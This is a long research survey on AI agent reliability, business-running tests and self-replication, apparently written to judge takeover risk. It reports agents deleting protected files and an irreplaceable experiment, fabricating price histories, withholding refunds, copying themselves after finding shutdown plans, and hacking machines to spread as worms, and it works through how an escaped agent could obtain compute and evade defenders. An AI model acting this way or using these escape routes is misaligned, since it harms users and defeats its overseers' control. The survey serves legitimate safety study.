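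Some of consistency's lag behind accuracy may come from the formula for the consistency score. If an agent improves from one success in ten attempts at a task to five in ten, its score falls from 0.64 to 0. Inconsistency also isn't always a weakness, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time can try again where a failed attempt does little harm.

### What changes as tasks get longer

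Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks to find out where agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. The researchers lengthen a task by adding steps that agents can't skip or by joining several tasks into one.

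Researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, for a total of over 3,100 runs. As they added subtasks, the success rate at first held steady or declined gradually, then dropped sharply towards zero. The drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. On robot tasks, the models did badly even when the tasks were only slightly longer.

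If every subtask had the same chance of failure, the success rate would drop most, in percentage points, at the start. A plateau followed by a collapse suggests that agents become more likely to fail each subtask as subtasks accumulate, which would fit the rising hazard rate that Zhao tentatively found. But the longer task sets also contained new tasks, which may have been harder for other reasons.

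The researchers checked an AI judge against a human on 40 runs, then used it to sort the failures into seven categories. Bad planning and lost information accounted for a large share. One agent was told not to modify sensitive system files, and later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. Unlike the museum's agent, this one still had the instruction in its context and disregarded it, so a larger context window would not have helped.

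Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their experiments are weak evidence for this because they tested only two models, both from 2025 and one of them a small version.

### After the first mistake

The largest study of recovery is Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal, 565 on repairs to real software, and 102 on analyses of biological data. Most of the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or open-weight models of about the same age. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the researchers released a selection of the labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

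A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and took the task off every path to a solution. A typo that the agent fixed along the way would not normally count, so agents probably recover from small errors more often than these figures suggest.

After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, their later reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed anything wrong. When they did notice, they usually did so because an error message had appeared. Without an error message, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

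Software repair and terminal work turned out very differently:

| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong, after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of all steps that were correct | 96% | 89% |

In both software repair and terminal work, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered. Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved most of the tasks. They recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed. Agents working in a terminal usually failed, even though they noticed most of their mistakes. They recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't.

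Rahman and colleagues think the explanation is feedback. An agent can see from a failing software test that something is broken, and from a passing one that the repair worked, even if it never works out what it did wrong. This matters for takeover scenarios because an agent acting against people's wishes would often get worse feedback than either group had. For example, investigators who have spotted an intruder don't alert it.

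The third row of the table looks like strong evidence that one error makes another more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with simple sums, but some of the effect may come from pooling different runs, for the reason Zhao gives about hazard rates. If a few runs are bound to fail from the start and consist mostly of wrong steps, wrong steps will tend to follow one another in the pooled data even if no error causes the next.

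The table also shows a problem with Miranda's two-state process, in which an agent drifts off track and back on. After a wrong step, terminal agents took a correct one 42% of the time, but they rescued the whole task much less often. An agent can make sensible decisions again after it has ruined its chances of completing the task. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked fine by itself.

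A run can also be scored as a success even though the agent caused damage. In one run the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, but the agent finished its task and the benchmark scored the run as solved. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions. None were required for the task, and three quarters were irreversible.

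These results are provisional. AI judges, not people, decided whether an agent had noticed its mistake. The researchers call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because they rest on smaller samples, and the preprint still has placeholders for some results.

### Eighty-one turns of waiting

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent's first mistake led to complete failure, though no step looked like a crash. The agent worked in a simulated software company and was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server.

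Instead of searching the staff directory for Alex, the agent opened the user management page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then wrote a message addressed to Alex and sent it to somebody else. From then on it acted as if it had asked Alex and only had to wait for an answer. It waited for 81 turns, reporting each time that no reply had arrived, until the run ended. Evidence of the mistake had appeared on its screen twice. The agent never copied the code or restored the account's original name.

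A rule that halted the agent after ten turns of waiting would have saved money, but the server still wouldn't have been running. To recover, the agent needed to question its belief that Alex had the message, but it relied on that belief in all its later reasoning.

To find out how common this is, Wang, Wen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, and trace each failure to its origin. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

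In 29 runs, agents or their tools flagged a problem, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had made the old one fail.

The researchers selected only failed runs, so the sample excluded any run in which an agent spotted its error, fixed it and finished the job. It still included some repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than previous human annotators had, and in most of these the humans had marked a real error that the agents repaired before a different one caused the run to fail. The study is good evidence about what failure looks like but provides little evidence about how often agents recover. The researchers also haven't yet measured how well Claude's annotations agree with those of people.

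Some of the failures were hardly the agents' fault. In 26 of the 58 runs available from one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Claude also judged which safeguards could have caught the error in each run. An independent checker that read the evidence the agent neglected would have caught it in 74% of runs, clear task rules fixed at the start in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting in 43%. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have done the same thing. These are estimates, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

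### Going back to before the mistake

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did run that kind of experiment in *AgentRewind*. Each time the model makes a decision, their software saves a checkpoint of the agent's running text and the files it is working on. An agent that decides it is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the text and files from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

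One of their test runs includes a well-documented recovery. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library that reads FITS files, a format for astronomical images, and then catalogue a collection of them. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged to test whether the library would reject them. The agent had to leave those six unchanged.

The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. The program couldn't read the six damaged files, so it overwrote them with valid ones. The work then met 8 of the 10 requirements. The agent went back to the checkpoint just before the catalogue step, which restored the original files and kept the repaired library. It wrote a note warning that the setting was destructive. On the second try it used the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

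Zhuang and colleagues gave the same job to agents without this option. One agent could only continue from where it was. It made new damaged files that did not match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. Another had to start over after each failure, with only notes on its earlier attempts. It restarted 26 times, kept leaving out different parts of the job, and met 8 requirements.

The software also helped on average. On 82 engineering assignments, agents using GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without it and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each one with and without the software. Agents rescued 8% of these runs when they carried on from the point where they had got stuck, and 30% when they could rewind.

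The assignments came from the same researchers, and many include operations that can't be undone by ordinary means, which favors a tool built to undo things. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test from another group, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Removing the note cut success on the 82 assignments from 87.8% to 51.2%, which fits the worry of Wang, Wen and colleagues that a restored agent would just repeat its plan. When the software restored the agent's text but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% achieved by agents that couldn't rewind at all.

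The agent needs no human help while it works, but its environment helps it a great deal. After each submission, an automatic examiner identifies in plain language any requirement the agent has failed to meet, and the agent can keep trying until it has failed the same requirement five times in a row. The software can also restore every file to an earlier state. Zhuang and colleagues note that it can't undo anything outside those files, such as a request to another company's server. An agent writing a program to break into a network could therefore undo its mistakes in the code, but not the actions it took on the network during the break-in.

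These results also qualify Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold. For their main result, Zhuang and colleagues added rewinding to mini-SWE-agent, one of the scaffolds Rahman and colleagues studied. Scaffolds may make little difference when none of them gives the agent a good way to return to an earlier state.

### Training agents to correct themselves

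A model could also learn to recover without special software. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, started by testing Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two tests of tool use over several turns. According to an AI judge, the model made at least one error in 84% of its runs and later corrected 19% of its wrong steps. It corrected all of its errors in only 14% of the runs that had any.

Their method looks for points where the small model should have stopped to think. It compares several attempts at the same task to find where a worse one diverged from a better one, and it looks for loops in which an attempt returns to an earlier situation. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong. The software restores the simulated environment near that point, and the small model continues with the hint. If the outcome improves, training makes the new actions more likely. The text used for this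 update omits the hint, so the small model learns to act that way without one.

Training raised the model's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4. A standard training method had barely changed the share of wrong steps the model later corrected, but after this training the share was 2.5 percentage points higher than after the standard method. The trained model also made fewer errors, so better recovery probably explains only part of the higher score.

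Li and Cai describe an agent that corrected its own error. The agent had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It requested the conversion to dollars and set the limit in the same turn, entering 20,000. On the next turn it noticed, without being told, that this figure was in the wrong currency and changed the limit to 2,857.14. It could undo the error by overwriting one number.

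The gain in recovery is modest and comes from a model far weaker than the best ones. This approach matters for takeover scenarios because the improvement is in the weights, so an escaped agent would keep it without needing its developer's examiner or saved files. Training does require an environment that the developer can restore, which is easy to build for spending limits and very hard to build for a year of evading the police.

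### A second model as a checker

The remaining approach uses a separate model to check the agent's work. Large models are poor at finding exactly where a run went wrong. When Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to identify the first mistake, the best got it right in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed terminal runs. So the researchers trained a small model, Scout, on the human annotations, and it found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models.

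Using Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs (75.6% to 78.0%), and on the biological analyses (50.1% to 53.2%).

Once people have labelled the training runs, this works without human help, and because the researchers are releasing Scout, a rogue agent could use it too. The agent would have to pay for several attempts instead of one, and the task would have to let it make several complete attempts from the same starting point and discard all but the best. It could do this when writing code, but not when bribing an official, who would remember every attempt.

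Rahman and colleagues suggest that a checker could instead interrupt an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, but they haven't tested this. It would work better for actions that can't be undone, provided the warning came before the action.

### Whether stronger models still fail like this

Most of these studies describe agents that are no longer among the best. HORIZON used two models from 2025, most of the runs in the TRAVERSE study come from the same generation, and the 95 failed runs come from collections that other researchers published in 2025. The Princeton study includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the main AgentRewind results are for GPT-5.4. None of the six studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

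There are good reasons to expect agents to improve. On the AgentRewind assignments, GPT-5.4 completed 62% without rewinding, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 34%. OpenAI's agents also did much better at research tasks in October than in March. But neither comparison shows whether the better agents recover from more of their mistakes or just make fewer. The difference matters in a takeover scenario because an agent would face problems its training had not prepared it for and would probably make mistakes.

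The Princeton results are the best evidence that agents remain unreliable in some ways, because even the newest models tested gave inconsistent results from one attempt to the next. But those models are better than earlier models at avoiding rule-breaking and at estimating how often they succeed, so reliability has improved in other ways.

Agents may already find it easier to notice that a run has failed than to find the cause. As a judge of other agents' work, GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failed terminal runs, although about a fifth of the runs it flagged were fine. It identified the exact first mistake in only 32%, but came within three steps of it in 54%. An agent that could judge its own work this well would often know that it should go back, and roughly how far.

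To undo an error, an agent still needs an earlier state it can return to, and whether one exists is partly under its control. If the agent cataloguing the FITS files had copied the six damaged ones before running an unfamiliar program, it could have restored them without any special software. A more capable agent might make such copies routinely, and write its own tests when none were supplied. In 97% of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk beforehand. That suggests such precautions were far from universal among the agents they studied, although an action taken after making a backup might not have been counted as unsafe.

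## Whether agents can run a business or project for weeks

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep working effectively toward a goal for weeks when no single step is difficult. An agent repairing software usually finishes within hours, and a test can show whether the repair worked. Running a business has no set end point, and earlier decisions continue to matter, since an order from last month may still be tying up cash. The ability to run a business also matters for the takeover scenario in which an agent escapes and must earn or steal what it needs to keep running.

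### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the agent-testing company Andon Labs, built a simple test of this kind called *Vending-Bench*. It gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent emails wholesalers, sets prices, and tells a helper agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how many items customers buy at each price. The agent can see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

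Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task for five hours without preparation finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 without a sale, and every model had runs that went badly off course.

That run collapsed because the agent thought its goods had arrived when they were still on the way. The helper therefore found nothing to put in the machine. Checking again later would have solved the problem. Instead, the agent announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as theft. When the software kept telling it to continue, it answered that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement.

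Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and failed in different ways. o3-mini began describing its actions instead of calling its tools, and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, then hundreds of messages later inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

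Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents collapsed because their context had filled up. They found almost no correlation across models between when the context filled and when sales stopped. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse with more memory. Agents usually collapsed because of a false belief they never checked, as with the agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner to reply.

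These collapses are from an earlier test, which Andon Labs has since replaced with Vending-Bench 2. The new test runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, the agent's instructions also set a price of $100 per million tokens it produces.

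On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than the older Opus 5 ($11,182). These totals are not comparable with the 2025 scores because the rules changed. Astra's consistency is more informative. Its margin over five runs was about $1,100 either way, and a single early collapse would have made it far wider.

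Staying in business is still much easier than running a business well. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's average.

### What a simulated profit is worth

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, apparently because it kept suspecting a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report based on a post by Andon Labs, says the model remembered the benchmark's paper, including how the sales formula works. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It treated customers' complaints as exam questions, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the rules do include cheating suppliers. Its low score is therefore poor evidence about how it would run a real business, where it would have less reason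 to suspect a test.

High scores can also mislead because the simulation lets agents get away with misconduct. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories to get better deals from suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a version in which several agents compete at the same location. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. A real shop that did this would soon have trouble with card companies and regulators. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds, so cheating customers wasn't necessary for success.

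The simulation also provides much of what an escaped agent would struggle to get, such as starting money, a bank account and suppliers who will deal with it. Several research groups have since built more elaborate simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests set in online stores and a supermarket, and warns that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. More detail would help explain that, but simulated sales would still show only that an agent can sell to simulated customers.

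### Customers who take advantage

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. The customers were real people who could argue, lie and make jokes. Most were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave.

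Claudius lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

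On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which security staff explained the confusion as a prank. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The second false belief got the shop running again, but that isn't a reliable way to recover.

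In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which was among the most effective changes. Losing weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Claudius still couldn't make purchases without checking with a person.

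Adding an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, helped much less. Cash cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. This is a problem for any plan that relies on copies of an agent to catch each other's mistakes.

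Employees could still fool both agents. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until another employee told them it was illegal. US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee was now the chief executive, so the project's supervisors had to put Cash back in charge. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also tested the agents in their newsroom. The agents started with $1,000 and, as Futurism reports, went broke after buying a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

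Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them too eager to be nice. If so, the problems may not last. The models that cheated suppliers on Vending-Bench in 2026 were not too nice, though that was a simulation in which no one was trying to get free goods from them. An escaped agent would also meet worse people than office pranksters. If a criminal swindled it, it probably couldn't call the police or ask its developer to reverse the decision.

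### A shop that has to pay rent

Andon Labs set a harder test in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and interviewed the staff.

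People did some of the work that an independent agent would have to do for itself. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) cites a Business Insider interview in which Petersson said that Andon Labs had helped with the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. The company is also the employees' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. It recovered by getting an employee to come in at the last minute, which depended on that person being willing to help. In August, Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and that someone had to remind it. Andon Labs has also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

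After about five months, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000. Running the AI cost about the same amount, which Andon Labs paid separately. Rent for the five months was another $37,500, before stock and staff, so Luna came nowhere near covering its costs. Luna also priced a book that normally costs $25 at $48, which probably didn't help sales.

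Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. The founders didn't expect a profit, and an agent trying to support itself would be unwise to choose a physical shop in an expensive neighbourhood, since selling software or running scams requires no premises. The AI bill, roughly $4,000 a month, would be harder to avoid. An agent as active as Luna would need that much left over after its other expenses to keep running. Cheaper models would lower the bill but might make more mistakes.

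### Six days on a research question

Running a shop mainly tests whether an agent can stay organised, avoid being cheated and make money. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose projects that depend more on judgment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

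Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting chips, its own computer and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw itself, which the researchers patched. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would end up in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' success is strong evidence that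 technical errors are no longer the main thing that stops a good agent on a week-long project.

Poor judgment stopped the agents instead. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It never went back, although it had about 110 hours left. The researchers had provided AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a helper agent with a clean history and tried again, but they rarely did.

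They also managed their budgets badly. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to spend the money. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. An agent that depended on its own earnings could survive underspending much more easily than overspending.

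The researchers patched the bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. They acknowledge that two projects are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They also couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model. Still, a second model failed in similar ways, and agents in the AI Village, a project that sets agents open-ended goals, also chose their data badly when they tried to train a model. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an agent built and released an iPhone app without such trouble. An agent can test whether an app runs, but it has no similar test early in a research project to show that the whole approach is wrong.

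OpenAI's figures from its own research work also count tasks in which people helped. The company said in September that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. If that still held in October, when the success rate on such tasks was 35%, agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help. Some interventions may have been only short corrections.

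## Whether agents can obtain and keep computing power

Andon Labs paid for Luna's computing power, so Luna never had to find a machine to run on. An escaped agent would have to find hardware and keep it when the hardware's owners, the agent's developer or the police tried to take it away. Researchers have done much more testing of whether agents can copy themselves than of whether the copies would last.

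### How much memory a model takes

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in memory at once. The memory they take up is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A top-end AI processor might have 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 such processors. A model with 26 billion parameters at half a byte each needs about 13 gigabytes, which fits on one such processor or a good home computer. Using fewer bytes per parameter saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

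These are minimum figures, because the text the model is working on also takes up memory. Some of the strongest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The table compares three model sizes, assuming a 100-megabit-per-second connection and the rent of $1 an hour per chip from Segerie's example.

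| Model | Memory for weights | 80-gigabyte processors | Time to copy the weights | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 5,000 GB | 63 | 4.6 days | $45,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | 22 hours | $9,400 |
| 26 billion parameters, half a byte each | 13 GB | 1 | 17 minutes | $720 |

The largest model would fill eight servers with eight processors each, which is at the low end of the guesses in the Alignment Forum discussion. Renting hardware for the trillion-parameter model would cost more than twice Luna's sales of about $4,000 a month. But one installation can serve many agents at once, so an agent that could afford the first copy could add helpers cheaply.

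A small model is much easier to move, pay for and hide than a large one, but it makes more mistakes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer in his house and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with a tiny model is not much evidence, but an escaped agent would face the same trade-off, because the hardware that is easiest to get can only run small models, which are the least able to get more hardware.

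The trade-off changes as small models improve, because the same hardware can then run a more capable agent.

### The Fudan tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that AI could already copy itself. Their preprint, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), describes agents built on an open-weight model from Meta and another from Alibaba. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* gives their success rates over ten trials as 50% and 90%.

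A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), later tested 32 agents, each with a different model, ten times each. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy of an agent that uses a closed model stops working when the company running the model turns off its servers.

The researchers told each agent to replicate itself on a second virtual machine and gave it the login details. The agent had to gain access, transfer its weights and scaffold, install any missing software and start everything. A trial counted as a success if the model and the scaffold were both running on the second machine and the copy answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, and the best two did so in 70% of their trials.

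The smallest model to succeed had about 14 billion parameters. The study gives the model's success rate as 10% in the introduction and 30% in the results. Ten trials are too few to distinguish these rates reliably, because three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Critics pointed out how much help the agents had. Their weights were in a folder next to scripts for starting them, an 80-gigabyte processor was available for the copy, and nobody was trying to stop them. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades under harder conditions. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay on the 2024 study, accepts that the agents copied themselves and adapted to errors. It notes that they did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, and suggests asking which kinds of self-replication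 different systems can manage.

Pan and colleagues deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, and the successful Fudan agents worked out what was missing, which a simple virus can't do. The researchers also report cases from another scenario in which an agent doing an unrelated job found signs that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. But the copying was as easy as in the main test.

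### Four parts of the job

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers much of what the Fudan researchers supplied. It divides autonomous replication into obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and persisting there without humans regaining control. The institute tested each part separately in simulated settings.

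The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when p is only about 7%. That may be enough to rent a server, but it is much less useful against a security team, because a failed attempt may alert them.

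Models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable server or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They struggled mainly with getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at a simple identity check that required a selfie and a matching photo ID, though the institute expected better image generators to improve results on this check substantially.

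In the accompanying paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The tests may have underestimated the models, because some claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on. These refusals give little reason to expect that an agent that already wants to escape would also refuse.

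Failure on these tests is more informative than success. An agent that can't do one of the necessary parts probably can't do the whole job, but one that can do every part separately may still fail to combine them, as Anthropic's small models later did.

### Copies on machines the agents broke into

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palisade Research test that combined several parts of obtaining and keeping computing power. Agents had to break into a machine, install a model there and start it with a copy of their own scaffold and instructions.

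Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and its successor Opus 4.6 in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, and it ran on a single processor.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen models instead of copying themselves. A chain of copies that started with Opus 4.6 would therefore continue at Qwen's success rate rather than at 81%. Qwen3.6-27B's result is lower but more relevant to an escaped agent, because that model could run a copy of itself.

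A copy can repeat the process against a new target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a copy makes k attempts before somebody removes it, it leaves on average

R = k × p

new copies. The population tends to grow when R is above 1. At a 33% success rate, four attempts per copy are enough, and at 6%, a copy needs 17. Unreliable copies can therefore spread, as eggsyntax argued, but only if they survive long enough to keep trying.

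k might be very small in a network with good security. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared Palisade's test machines to "soft jelly". He thought even medium monitoring could make the results look much less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine is very noticeable. Jeff Watkins made a similar point to Live Science and said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present.

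Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is more worried by the same results. He thinks the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The jump from 6% to 81% supports his view that progress is rapid, at least in breaking into weak machines. But the test provides little evidence about whether anyone could shut down the copies, because it included no defenders trying to do so.

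*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. The worm ran open-weight models on the machines it captured, so it needed no account with an AI company, and each further infection cost the attacker nothing. This partly answers Rob T. Lee's argument that a swarm's need for computing power gives defenders a way to restrain it.

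The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network, and produced up to seven generations of copies. Captured machines with powerful processors could run the model for copies on weaker ones, so it did not have to fit on every machine.

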